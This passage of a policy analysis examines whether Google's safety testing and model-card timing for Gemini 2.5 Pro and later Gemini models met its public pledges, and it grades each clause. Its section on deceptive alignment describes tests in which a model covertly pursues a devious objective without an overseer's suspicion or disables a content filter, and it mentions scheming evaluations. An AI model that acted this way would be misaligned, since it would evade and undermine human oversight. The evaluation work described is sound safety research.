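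Reed and colleagues, two of whom work at the research organization GovAI, also checked three companies' documents against a list of what a report on biological and chemical tests should contain. They used the June version of Google's card. Counting criteria met only in part, Google met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, while OpenAI met up to 11 of 20 for its o3 model and Anthropic up to 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4. However, only Google gave confidence intervals for the virology test.

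The checklist measures reporting, so a company could test its models well and still score badly. Applying it also requires judgment. Only one analyst assessed Google's card at first, but all three authors then reviewed the result. Reed and colleagues also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing the paper.

### Machine learning research

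Google's only test in this domain was RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. In one, Gemini has to speed up a training script without changing the model that the script produces. Google left out two tasks that need internet access, which it blocks for security reasons.

RE-Bench scores show how far a solution gets from a poor starting point toward a good human-written solution:

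normalized score = (model's score − starting score) / (human solution's score − starting score)

If the starting solution earns 100 points and the human solution earns 200, a model that earns 173 has a normalized score of 0.73. A score above 1 means the model beat the human solution.

In the revised card, Google reported an average of 0.73. On 28 April it had reported about 0.15, according to Stein-Perlman. The model had not changed, and almost all of the difference came from the scoring method. Google first scored single attempts, then switched to the method of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and created RE-Bench. METR's method gives the model 32 hours in total, which can be split into, for example, 43 runs of 45 minutes, and for most tasks only the best run counts. If a model has a 10% chance of finding a good solution in one run, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 43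 runs. The new method is more realistic because a company using AI for research would also keep only the best result.

Google didn't fully adapt its argument to the new score. It still put the model at "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance" on average in the revised card, and cited its "poor median performance" as evidence that it could not speed up research much. These figures may well be accurate for a typical attempt, but the best of many attempts better indicates how much research the model could do. By that measure, the model was much closer to the experts.

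Google dropped that argument in June, when it reported that the model's best solutions scored between 50% and 125% of the best human ones. The model still had not crossed the alert threshold for Machine Learning R&D Autonomy Level 1, because Google had set it "higher than the human performance". Google reasonably explained that RE-Bench tasks are short and need little background knowledge, so AI systems should match people on them long before they can run a research program. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post made a similar case for high thresholds in general, arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job.

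The threshold would be easier to accept if Google had published it in advance. Outsiders first learned that it was above human level when the model was already beating human solutions on two tasks, and they can't check whether Google chose it before seeing the scores. Mowshowitz thought scores were gradually rising in general and expected Google to loosen its criteria in response, though he hoped to be wrong.

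Google had no dedicated test for the other level in this domain, Uplift Level 1, and its verdict was "Likely no". It reasoned that a model so far from automating research would probably not speed it up substantially either. Google had rejected that kind of inference in cybersecurity, because a model that can't complete an attack alone may still make human attackers faster. The same could be true of researchers. Google's "likely" reflects some of this uncertainty. Mowshowitz gave Google credit for admitting it, and would have been surprised if the model had reached the level.

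### Deceptive alignment

The tests for deceptive alignment measure whether a model could undermine human control, not whether it is inclined to. Google tested two abilities separately, and a model would need both to reach either CCL in this domain.

One ability is stealth, tested in five challenges where the model has to achieve a devious objective without making an overseer suspicious. For example, a model working in customer support can resolve more tickets by breaking the company's rules, but only if it isn't caught. The other ability is situational awareness, which means understanding and using the details of its own setup. In one of the 11 situational awareness challenges, the model may have to find and turn off a swear-word filter before it can write an angry email.

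The March model solved 2 of the 5 stealth challenges and 2 of the 11 situational awareness challenges. In its two best stealth challenges, it succeeded about 45% and 35% of the time, which Google called similar to human performance. On 8 of the situational awareness challenges, it failed in all 50 attempts. Google's reassurance therefore rests mainly on the model's poor situational awareness. If later models improved at that, the stealth results would be much less reassuring.

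In June, Google repeated the totals with slightly different success rates and said it had tested the March preview. It still concluded that no version up to the final one, labeled 06-17, had reached a CCL. In this domain, Google inferred its conclusion about the final model from tests of a version almost three months older.

### External tests and missing information

Google mentioned in the expanded card that outsiders had also tested whether its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did not name the testers or report what they found. PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* criticized Google for not mentioning any external testing in the first card.

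Google described the external tests at more length in the technical report but still did not name the testers. The testers had several weeks with the 05-06 preview, released six weeks after the launch, and did not test the final model. Google let them turn down or switch off the safety filters, as any AI Studio user could. They designed their own methods and wrote their reports independently, but Google's staff rated the severity of the findings and published only a summary.

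The outside testers' findings mostly agreed with Google's. In one exercise, experts in biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers planning a mission with limited time and resources. They often got accurate information about experiments and problem-solving, but the steps were too general to help an attacker. Another group found the answers on radiological and nuclear weapons accurate but not detailed enough to act on. A third group tested for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, and rated Gemini about as capable of it as other models. The cyber testers found a marked improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro. These findings give Google's verdicts some independent support, but without scores or the original reports, readers have to trust Google's summary.

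They also have to trust that the tests brought out the best the model could do. Google based most of its verdicts on the model failing at something, and a model can fail because it has poor scaffolding or the wrong tools. Stein-Perlman argued that AI companies often underestimate their models in this way, and cited a set of Meta's cyber tests on which the model's score rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers repeated them with a better setup. Google described its setup for the June cyber tests as "simple". It checked samples of the model's attempts for technical errors and cheating, and reported no errors that it believed would invalidate the results. Such checks can reveal a broken test, but not how much better the model would do with more sophisticated tools.

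Google's documentation was about average for the leading developers that published such results. In *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, counted 8 pages on frontier risks in the expanded card, 36 in Anthropic's document for Claude 4, 16 in OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini, and 1 in Meta's for Llama 4. The Anthropic and OpenAI documents each cover two models. The institute found none from xAI for Grok 3. It rated the expanded card's level of detail as high in three domains and moderate for biological and chemical weapons.

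Even after the technical report, Google had not published a numerical alert threshold for any of the seven levels.

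## Did the release break Google's promises?

Within days of the launch, critics accused Google of breaking its promises. In March 2025, Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and argued that it broke Google's 2023 promise to the White House. Bankston made a similar charge in April. PauseAI held a protest in June, and on 29 August its UK branch published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive in which 60 British parliamentarians, later 63, complained of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

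Google denied breaking its promises. It had called the charge "inaccurate" in April, and on the day of the letter a spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul.

The two sides disagreed about whether a promise to report on a model means reporting by the day of release, whether Google had deployed a model that it still called experimental, and whether it had tested the model properly before the public got it. In the replies that reporters quoted, Google did not dispute that the pledges covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. The White House and Seoul pledges apply only to models at or beyond the industry's frontier. Transformer pointed out that Google had announced the model as state-of-the-art on many benchmarks, and Nolan and Kahn thought it "almost certainly" in scope. Google would have had trouble arguing otherwise after promoting the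 model as its best and a leader in the field.

### Whether a promise to report includes a deadline

Stein-Perlman, who had criticized Google's test results in June, doubted that a late report broke any pledge. None of the pledges sets a date, and Google published a report, so on a literal reading it kept its promises to report.

Google's description of its practice that spring fits this reading. In its answers to the G7 code's questionnaire, Google (2025) wrote that it publishes model cards and technical reports "regularly". Asked how its reports reflect significant new releases, it described only its annual progress reports on responsible AI. Google dated these answers 22 April, four weeks after the launch, so they are poor evidence of what it had meant in 2023 or 2024. But they show that Google was not acknowledging any duty to publish a model card on release day while facing criticism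 for a late one.

One objection is that if a company promises to report on each release, most listeners will assume the report comes with the release, because that is when people start using the model and need the information. A company that meant to allow itself more time could have said so, for example by promising a report within two months.

The wording of the White House commitment also favors the critics. Under it, reports should include the results of adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". Such testing serves its purpose only if the company does it before deployment, so by release day the results should already exist and the company only has to write them up.

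When a contract sets no date, courts in Britain and the United States usually expect each side to meet its obligations within a reasonable time. The pledges were not contracts, but the same standard seems fair for them. Under it, Google did not break its word as soon as it released the model without a card, but it would have done so by waiting years to publish one.

A reasonable deadline depends partly on how it would affect the testing. If staff have to publish a report by launch day, they may rush the tests or neglect more important safety work. Giving them another month could produce better results and a more useful document.

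That argument assumes the launch date is fixed. If Google were willing to hold a launch until its testers had finished, a release-day deadline would give them more time. But a company competing with OpenAI and Anthropic may be more willing to hurry its testers than to delay its model, so the worry is reasonable. Still, it justifies delaying the write-up but not the testing. Google had separately promised in Seoul to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Once it had done that, it could have published its verdicts in a paragraph on launch day and the details later.

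If the limit were one month, Google would have published the first card on time, but without frontier safety results. The expanded card, which included those results, would have been three days late.

Stein-Perlman also thought public release was the wrong moment to focus on, partly because most of the risk comes from models that companies use internally. That may be true, but it doesn't help Google much, because companies often use a model internally before they release it and so would have reason to report on it sooner. Outsiders can also only hold Google to what it promised, and the White House commitment is about public releases.

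In the Seoul text, the companies also said that their approaches might evolve, and that if so they would "provide transparency on this, including their reasons", according to the copy in AGORA. In the first card, Google gave no reason for its schedule of one technical report per model family, after general availability. Google owed the public an explanation if this schedule was a change of approach. If it had been the policy all along, Google could have avoided much of the dispute by publishing the policy before the launch.

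### Whether Google had deployed an "experimental" model

The fullest public defense came on 3 April from Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, in an interview with TechCrunch. As TIME recounts it, she said Google uses experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve the model before a production launch. She said Google had already run the safety tests and would publish a model card describing them at that launch. Doshi was therefore using the experimental label to explain the missing model card, not to claim that Google could skip the tests.

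The idea behind exempting experimental models from full documentation is sensible. Software companies routinely release trial versions because users find faults that staff miss, and Google warned developers not to build products on its experimental models. It also replaced those models often, so a long report on one might be out of date within weeks. If every trial version needed full documentation, a company might run fewer trials and learn about its model's faults later.

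The parliamentarians answered that calling a publicly accessible model experimental "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". They said a frontier system that anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared the release in TIME to a carmaker asking the public to try out a new vehicle and give feedback when the brakes fail.

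The signatories have the better argument, though Croft's comparison is a little unfair, since Google said it had tested the model and nobody has shown that the March version hurt anyone. Doshi's explanation depends on the release being limited, but Google had opened the model to free users of its app days before she gave it. An experimental label warns customers that a model may change or disappear. It doesn't stop anyone from using the model for a cyberattack, and an attacker has little reason to care whether the model is ready for production. The Seoul text asks companies to consider "foreseeable use and misuse", which depends on what a model can do and who can get it. Limits on how many requests a user can make would slow an attacker down and somewhat reduce the expected harm, but a model with those limits has still been deployed.

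Google's own conduct also undermines the defense. It published the first card on 16 April, when it relabeled the model a preview, two months before general availability. If the preview needed a card in April, it is hard to see why the identical experimental model didn't need one in March. Google may have just needed three more weeks to write it, which would be understandable, but Doshi gave a different reason.

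The label matters less for pledges about releases than for pledges about deployment. The White House commitment covers "public releases" and the G7 code covers "releases", and an app open to hundreds of millions of people is a public release whatever Google calls the model inside it. But paragraph I of the Seoul commitments requires a company to assess risks before "deploying" a model, and the first action of the G7 code asks for the same. The Seoul text defines frontier AI and home governments but not deployment.

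Whether Google kept these two clauses could depend on how "deployment" is defined. If Google deployed the model when it became generally available on 17 June, it published its frontier safety results 50 days before deployment and kept its promise. If it deployed the model on 25 March, it had to finish assessing the risks by then.

### What Google tested before release

Transformer complained in March that without a card "we have no idea if Google actually did any safety evaluations". Google then said, in its statement of 2 April and in Doshi's interview the next day, that it had tested the model before releasing it, so outsiders at least had Google's word that it had done some.

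The statement did not establish whether Google had finished its tests for dangerous capabilities by 25 March, because it could have referred only to content-safety tests.

Google might have complied with paragraph I even if it was still testing in April, because the paragraph requires companies to "assess the risks" without specifying how. Google could count its inference from the Gemini 2.0 tests as an assessment, though a weak one for a model it considered a marked improvement.

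In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the background document for the letter, PauseAI accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of paragraph I, because the first card came almost a month after release and didn't mention external testing. It used the word "explicitly" only for paragraph VIII, which requires companies to explain how outsiders such as governments take part, if they do.

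### Who else tested the model, and when

Before publishing their 9 April article, Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, or to its American counterpart. The spokesperson's statement did not answer the question. Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini, so its silence did not establish whether it had submitted this one. Nolan and Kahn wrote that the silence was "potentially" a violation of paragraph VIII.

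Google could argue that Paragraph VIII, which is about "the process of assessing the risks" of a company's models, asks for a general explanation, not a list of testers for every release. Google gave one in its answers under the G7 code. It said that independent groups evaluate its frontier models where appropriate and design their own tests. Some work on this full-time and others for a day or two each week, and they report their results to Google's development team and governance bodies.

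But the same answers make the silence about Gemini 2.5 Pro harder to justify, because Google disclosed in them that "a government body" had helped to test Gemini 1.5. It is hard to see what harm Google would have done by saying whether one had also tested the newer model. Paragraph VIII has no exception for sensitive information, and Google could have kept the promise simply by answering that no government had tested the model yet.

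Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. Almost five months later, in August, a spokesperson told TIME that Google had shared the model with UK AISI and a "diverse group of external experts". These included Vaultis, the security company Dreadnode, and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. But Google had given UK AISI the model only after the release.

That detail affects how to read the statement Google issued the same day. "As part of our development process," the spokesperson wrote, "our models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI". Most people would take this to mean UK AISI had checked the model before the public could use it. The statement can still be accurate, because Google kept developing Gemini 2.5 Pro until June, but without the detail it would have misled many readers.

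By Google's account, UK AISI did not help assess the model before its public release. Google has not said how long after 25 March the institute received the model, so it is unclear whether UK AISI had time to test it before general availability in June.

Some critics go further and infer that if even UK AISI had no early access, probably no other outsider did. This is a reasonable guess. The first card mentioned no external tests, and the external testers that Google described in June had worked on a preview from May. But a company can hire a specialist firm under a confidentiality agreement more easily than it can arrange access for a foreign government. The first card also left out nearly everything about dangerous capabilities, so the lack of any mention of external testers is weak evidence that there were none. TIME did not report when Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis received the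 model. None of this shows that Google skipped its internal tests.

Google's later statements don't settle the matter. Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says the company had worked with UK AISI since November 2023 to test "our most capable models". It also names the same three organizations as partners, but gives no dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

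Outsiders can't easily get the dates from the British government either. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) republishes a minister's January 2026 answer to a parliamentary question about early access to other companies' models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give "a running commentary" on which models the institute had received, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Google's own statements are therefore the main public evidence about UK AISI's access.

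Giving UK AISI the model late did not by itself break a pledge. Under paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or their home governments. Google's home government is the United States, not the UK. In the first White House commitment, companies promised internal and external red-teaming, drawing on independent experts, "for all major public releases of new models within scope". This is a firmer commitment to outside testing, but it does not mention governments or require the outside testing to finish before release.

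Late access makes the testing less useful. If UK AISI finds a dangerous ability before a launch, the company can add protections or wait, but after a launch people may already be exploiting it. Governments sought early access at the Bletchley summit in 2023, where four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to provide it, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records Narayan telling Parliament in October 2025 that UK AISI tests models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration" with the developers, which means that early testing depends on their consent.

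### How OpenAI, Meta and xAI compared

Stein-Perlman also objected that Google was an odd target, because it was at worst the third-best developer at publishing test results, and Meta and xAI were far worse.

The record for 2025 mostly supports this. Meta's card for Llama 4, which came out that April, was about as short and thin as Google's first card, according to Kahn and Nolan. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had still not published any safety report for it when the letter appeared at the end of August.

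OpenAI's record was mixed. It released Deep Research, a tool for long research tasks, in February without a safety report and published one 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. OpenAI did at least give the newsletter Transformer some information about its testing when asked, while Google DeepMind had not replied by publication. In April, OpenAI said it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". The claim was defensible, since OpenAI's reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the level that would block a release. Without new results, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

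On 16 April, the day Google's first card came out, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which were among the most capable models of their time. It had published a safety report on them by the next day, which weakens any claim that Google needed five weeks to document a major release.

OpenAI also rewrote its safety framework that week. Among other changes, it dropped persuasion from the risks it would assess before a release. Experts disagreed about the changes, but some praised OpenAI for making them openly, which is roughly what a company should do under the Seoul text when it changes its approach.

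This affects whether critics treated Google fairly, but not whether Google kept its promises. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was concerned about other companies too and had focused on Google because it was close by. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where a letter from British politicians might have more influence than it would with Meta or xAI in the United States. There was also a case for paying more attention to the strongest model. Transformer said it could not think of a more significant release that had come with no safety information.

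After others pointed out the wording of paragraphs I and VIII and what Google had told TIME about UK AISI, Stein-Perlman agreed that on balance Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments for Gemini 2.5, but added that perhaps these particular commitments didn't matter very much. The two views are compatible, since a company can break a promise without making anyone noticeably less safe. The parliamentarians worried more about precedent. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argued that if companies like Google treat the commitments as optional, "we risk a dangerous race" to deploy ever more powerful AI without proper safeguards.

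### The letter's demands and the replies

PauseAI had already set out its demands for a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. The group expected more than 100 people and called it its biggest protest to date. The demands on PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) are the same three that the parliamentarians endorsed in August. They asked Google to:

1. define "deployment" so that a publicly accessible model counts as deployed;
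2. publish a specific timeline for releasing the safety evaluation reports of all future models;
3. state for each release which government agencies and independent third parties take part in testing, and exactly when they do so.

PauseAI's demands go further than the three pledges, although it presented them as a request that Google "honour the promises they've already made". None of the pledges defines deployment, sets a date for reports or requires a company to publish its testers' schedules. The demands are better understood as proposals to fill these gaps, and they are well chosen, because each would settle a question that the Gemini 2.5 Pro launch left open.

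The letter was also less precise than PauseAI's background document. The signatories wrote that "only a minimal 'model card'" appeared a month after the launch, and complained that it had no substantive detail about external evaluations. The cards did contain little about outside testers. But the letter doesn't mention the frontier safety results in the expanded card or the section on external tests in the technical report, both of which Google had published by August.

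Politicians from more than ten parties signed the letter. They sat in both houses at Westminster and in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, with about a fifth in the House of Commons. PauseAI's volunteers had written to their MPs asking them to sign. The letter was not an official finding by Parliament.

Google told the press that it stood by its testing and reporting, and repeated that it was fulfilling its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Neither Nolan nor TIME reported any response to the three demands. Google did partly meet the third demand by giving TIME the names of some testers, but only for one model and without exact dates.

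The British government did not say whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. In written parliamentary questions, the technology secretary was asked on 24 June whether he would hold talks with Google about its compliance, and on 2 July what assessment he had made of that compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, gave the same reply to both, on 2 July (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025) and 7 July (also on Parallel Parliament). She wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was in discussions with the major developers, and she welcomed Google's latest safety framework.

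Viscount Colville, who later signed the letter, tried again in the House of Lords on 21 July. He said that companies including Google had agreed at Bletchley not to release a frontier model without also publishing a safety card that described the tests and named the testers. The commitment he described is stricter than any in the White House, G7 or Seoul texts. He asked whether Google's failure to provide such a card strengthened the case for putting safety testing on a statutory basis. Lord Vallance, the science minister, described UK AISI's work in reply and did not mention Google, according to the record on Parallel Parliament.

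Ministers had reason to be cautious, because UK AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models, and a public finding against Google could have put that access at risk. The government has not given this as its reason, but it was seeking closer ties. In December 2025 it agreed a wider partnership with Google DeepMind. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes "two years of productive partnership" and does not mention the dispute. In February 2026 a minister told the Lords that Google DeepMind would give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, as Parallel Parliament records.

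### A judgment on each clause

The judgments below use 25 March as the deployment date. Where a promise sets no deadline, the standard is a reasonable time, taken as about a month for a report.

| Pledge | What Google undertook | Judgment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, first commitment | Internal and external red-teaming for major public releases | Unclear | Outsiders tested a later preview. Google has not said whether any of them tested the March version. |
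| White House, sixth commitment | Publish a report on each significant release, including safety test results | Unclear | Google published the frontier safety results after 34 days, which is on the edge of a reasonable time. |
| G7 code, first action | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and during deployment | Unclear | Google has not said whether it finished its tests for dangerous capabilities before launch. |
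| G7 code, third action | Publish meaningful information on each significant release | Unclear | The 34-day delay is again on the edge of a reasonable time, and Google's tie to this code is looser. |
| Seoul, preamble | Publicly report capabilities and limitations | Kept | The first card covered both after 22 days. This clause does not require safety test results. |
| Seoul, paragraph I | Assess risks before deployment | Unclear | Google says it tested before launch, but not whether it had finished its tests for dangerous capabilities. |
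| Seoul, paragraph I | Consider outside evaluations, as appropriate | Unclear | UK AISI received the model too late. Google has not said whether it had results from anyone else, and the wording leaves it much discretion. |
| Seoul, paragraph VII | Be publicly transparent about how it assesses and manages risks | Kept | By 28 April Google had published its framework and a verdict on every critical capability level. It withheld its numerical thresholds, but the clause allows some secrecy. |
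| Seoul, paragraph VII | Share fuller details with trusted actors such as its home government, as appropriate | Unclear | UK AISI received the model. Google has not said what else it shared, or whether the US government received anything. |
| Seoul, paragraph VIII | Explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks, if they do | Broken until 29 August 2025 | Google left a direct question about government testers unanswered for almost five months, and its documents did not answer it either. |

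## Did later model cards arrive when the models did?

Google's documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro ended up much fuller than they began. Google may have changed how it releases models and made the card part of every launch from then on, or it may have repaired this one launch because journalists and campaigners were watching. It never said it had made a mistake, and in the May revision of the card it dropped its promise of regular reports on dangerous capabilities.

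If Google adopted a new practice after Gemini 2.5, later models should have had cards from the day they were released, including previews and models that few reporters wrote about. If it only fixed the Gemini 2.5 launch, the delays should have returned once attention moved on. Publication dates are the easiest part of the record to check, but they don't show how good a card is, since a company can publish a nearly empty one on time.

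### Google's record before Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's model cards from before Gemini 2.5 Pro don show a consistent record of publishing on time. Google DeepMind's list of model cards gives no date for the Gemini 1.5 card, so it doesn't show whether that model's safety results came out with the model or later. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash as an experimental model in December 2024 and made it generally available in February 2025, but the list dates its card to 15 April, about two months after companies could start building products on the model.

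Gemini 2.0 Flash had its production launch without a model card, which undermines Tulsee Doshi's explanation that the 2.5 Pro card would come with that model's production launch.

Gemini 2.0 Pro has no card on the list, apparently because Google released it "as an experimental model only", as a footnote puts it. The footnote was still there in November 2026.

The list dates the card for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, to 10 April 2025 and the card for 2.0 Flash to 15 April. The first 2.5 Pro card followed on 16 April. With three cards dated within a week, Google appears to have been clearing a backlog, although the list gives only each card's latest update, and the cards for the two older models may have first appeared a little earlier. Either way, the late card for 2.5 Pro was fairly normal for Google that spring, so a return to its old habits would have meant more late cards.

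### The dates for each release

The table counts days from when the public could first use a model at any stage of release. This includes access limited to paying subscribers but not access for testers and partners whom Google selected. For comparison, Google published the first card for the original Gemini 2.5 Pro after 22 days and its frontier safety results after 34.

| Model | First public access | First card covering it | Gap in days |
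|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash | April 2025 (preview) | By 20 May 2025 | Unclear |
| 2.5 Pro, May preview | 6 May 2025 | 9 May 2025 | 3 |
| 2.5 Pro, June preview | 5 June 2025 | By 27 June 2025 | At most 22 |
| 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 0 |
| 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 (preview) | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| 3 Flash | December 2025 | By 17 December 2025 | Probably 0 |
| 3.1 Pro, inside Deep Think | About 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | About 7 |
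| 3.1 Pro, under its own name | 19 February 2026 (preview) | 19 February 2026 | 0 |
| 3.5 Flash | Unclear | By 19 May 2026 | Unclear |
| 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | By 21 July 2026 | Probably 0 |
| 3.7 Flash | About 12 August 2026 | By 13 August 2026 | Probably 0 or 1 |
| 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 0 |
| 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 0 |

Most of the card dates come from Google's list. A card that Google last updated on launch day must have existed by then, so the zeros are fairly reliable where the launch date is known. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a page in its model database, confirms the launch date for 3.1 Pro.

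The release dates for the Flash models depend more on inference. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 3.1 Pro for ‘complex problem-solving’* says 3 Flash came out a month after 3 Pro, which fits the date of its card. Analytics Vidhya's *Gemini 3.6 Flash Is Here* says Google shipped 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite together; their cards have the same date. SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* places the 3.8 Flash launch three weeks after Google's previous release, so 3.7 Flash probably came out within a day or so of its card. ThreatCluster's *Google launches Fairwind Program for advanced cyber defense* dates the September announcement to the 2nd.

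There is less evidence about when 2.5 Flash first had a model card. In its conference post of May 2025, Google called the card "updated", so an earlier version existed, but the post doesn't give its date. It is also unclear when a card first covered the June preview of 2.5 Pro, which Google replaced with the final model after 12 days. If the card of 27 June was the first, it came out after the preview had been replaced, though readers already had the technical report of 17 June.

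Google's list is better evidence that a card existed than of what it contained on a given day. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes results from testing the model in Deep Think mode and describes them as consistent with the "original" assessment. Google had not yet opened that mode to subscribers when it launched 3 Pro, so it seems to have added the results later. The list still gives 18 November as the date of the latest update.

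Even with these gaps, the delays clearly shrank. Of the models released since August 2025 with confirmed launch dates, only the one inside Deep Think in February 2026 came out noticeably before its card. This suggests that Google changed its practice beyond the 2.5 Pro launch, since models such as 3.8 Flash had no noticeable delay even though they attracted far less attention from safety campaigners.

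The Flash releases are weaker evidence than the others, though, because Google can write a Flash card quickly if it relies on tests of a stronger model, as it did for 2.5 Flash. Google had stronger reasons to run new tests for Deep Think, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and Argon.

Publishing on time also matters more than it did in 2025, because Google now replaces its models faster. It updated the 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash cards on 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. If Google had taken 34 days after launch to publish the safety results for 3.7 Flash, they would have come out in mid-September, about two weeks after 3.8 Flash.

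### Deep Think in 2025

Google showed 2.5 Deep Think at its developer conference on 20 May 2025, while it was still revising the documents for 2.5 Pro. It reported strong scores on hard mathematics and coding tests but did not release the model. Google wrote that it was taking "extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and get more advice from safety experts because Deep Think was "defining the frontier". In the meantime, only trusted testers could use the model, through Google's programming interface.

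Google released Deep Think on 1 August, after a 73-day wait. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) has the same date and includes frontier safety results. Willison (2025), in *Deep Think in the Gemini app*, noted that the model was available only to subscribers of Google's Ultra plan, at $250 a month.

Google delayed the model despite competitive pressure to launch, which is the best evidence that it had changed its approach. By Google's own figures, the model beat OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 on all four benchmarks in the card.

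Safety testing may not account for the whole delay. Google was also collecting feedback on how well the model worked and continuing to develop it. The released version was a faster variation of a model that had reached the gold-medal standard at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, where it took hours over each problem. Google probably spent some of the 73 days making the model practical for everyday use.

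Google also did not finish its assessment before the release. It reported in the card that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that "further study is required" to decide whether it had reached the critical capability level. As a precaution, Google added protections and wrote an internal safety case. Its framework requires a safety case before general availability only for a model that has reached such a level.

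Publishing an unfinished assessment on launch day is still much better than publishing nothing. Subscribers and outside experts could read that Google was unsure about the risk of biological weapons, and they could read what it was doing in the meantime.

Google took a similar approach in November, when *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* said the company was giving safety testers access to the next version of Deep Think before offering it to Ultra subscribers.

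### The Deep Think upgrade of February 2026

The clearest lapse came three months later, when Google released an upgrade to the same product with no safety results. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced "a major upgrade" that was available to Ultra subscribers at once. Selected researchers, engineers and companies could also apply to use it through the API.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the card. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes him as saying it "seems nuts" not to produce one after such a jump in capabilities. Calvin also complained that companies that disclose risks attract scrutiny, while those that disclose nothing "get a free pass".

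According to Mowshowitz, Google first made a statement that it had to correct. It then argued that the upgrade did not trigger any requirement under its Frontier Safety Framework, but said it had run additional safety tests anyway and would share them shortly. Mowshowitz welcomed the tests but called both the argument and the delay "unacceptable".

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were focused on the wrong problem. He argued that a model's abilities now depend heavily on how much computation it can use while answering, and that anyone willing to pay could build software to make an existing model think for longer. If Deep Think only did that, it added little danger. He thought it would be better to test every model with a large amount of computation when it first comes out, instead of waiting for the company to sell that extra computation as a product.

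Mowshowitz replied that if outsiders could already build something as good as Deep Think, Google should have tested 3 Pro that way at its launch, and if they couldn't, Deep Think needed its own tests. He also thought that working out how to use so much computation well is a large part of the difficulty, so a malicious user who can spend $1,000 on a question by pressing a button is better off than one who first has to build the software.

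Brown's general point about testing is good, but it turned out not to apply here. A week later, Google explained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* that the new model was the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the Deep Think results. Subscribers were using a newer model, so nobody outside Google could have matched the upgrade by building better software around 3 Pro.

Google's position also seemed inconsistent with its earlier practice. In August 2025 it had run full evaluations on Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from 2.5 Pro. In February it reported that 3.1 Pro had more than doubled 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of solving unfamiliar logic puzzles, and that Deep Think scored higher still. A jump that large is a good reason to check for the ability to build weapons, even though puzzle scores don't measure it.

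Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) came out with the model on 19 February. It describes a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode". Google concluded that the model had reached no critical capability level.

The delay was therefore about a week, and it affected people on Google's most expensive plan. That is well within a month, which seems a reasonable time for a report under the public pledges. The delay is still evidence against Google having adopted a firm rule. The card arrived on time for the model's official launch, but the public had already been using the model under another name, and Google first responded that it had no obligation to report.

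### Gemini 4 Argon

In autumn 2026, Google again announced a model before releasing it. On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced Google's new frontier model in *Gemini 4 Argon* and said it would be "rolling out soon". Google published benchmark scores that day, but most people could not try the model for another 13 days.

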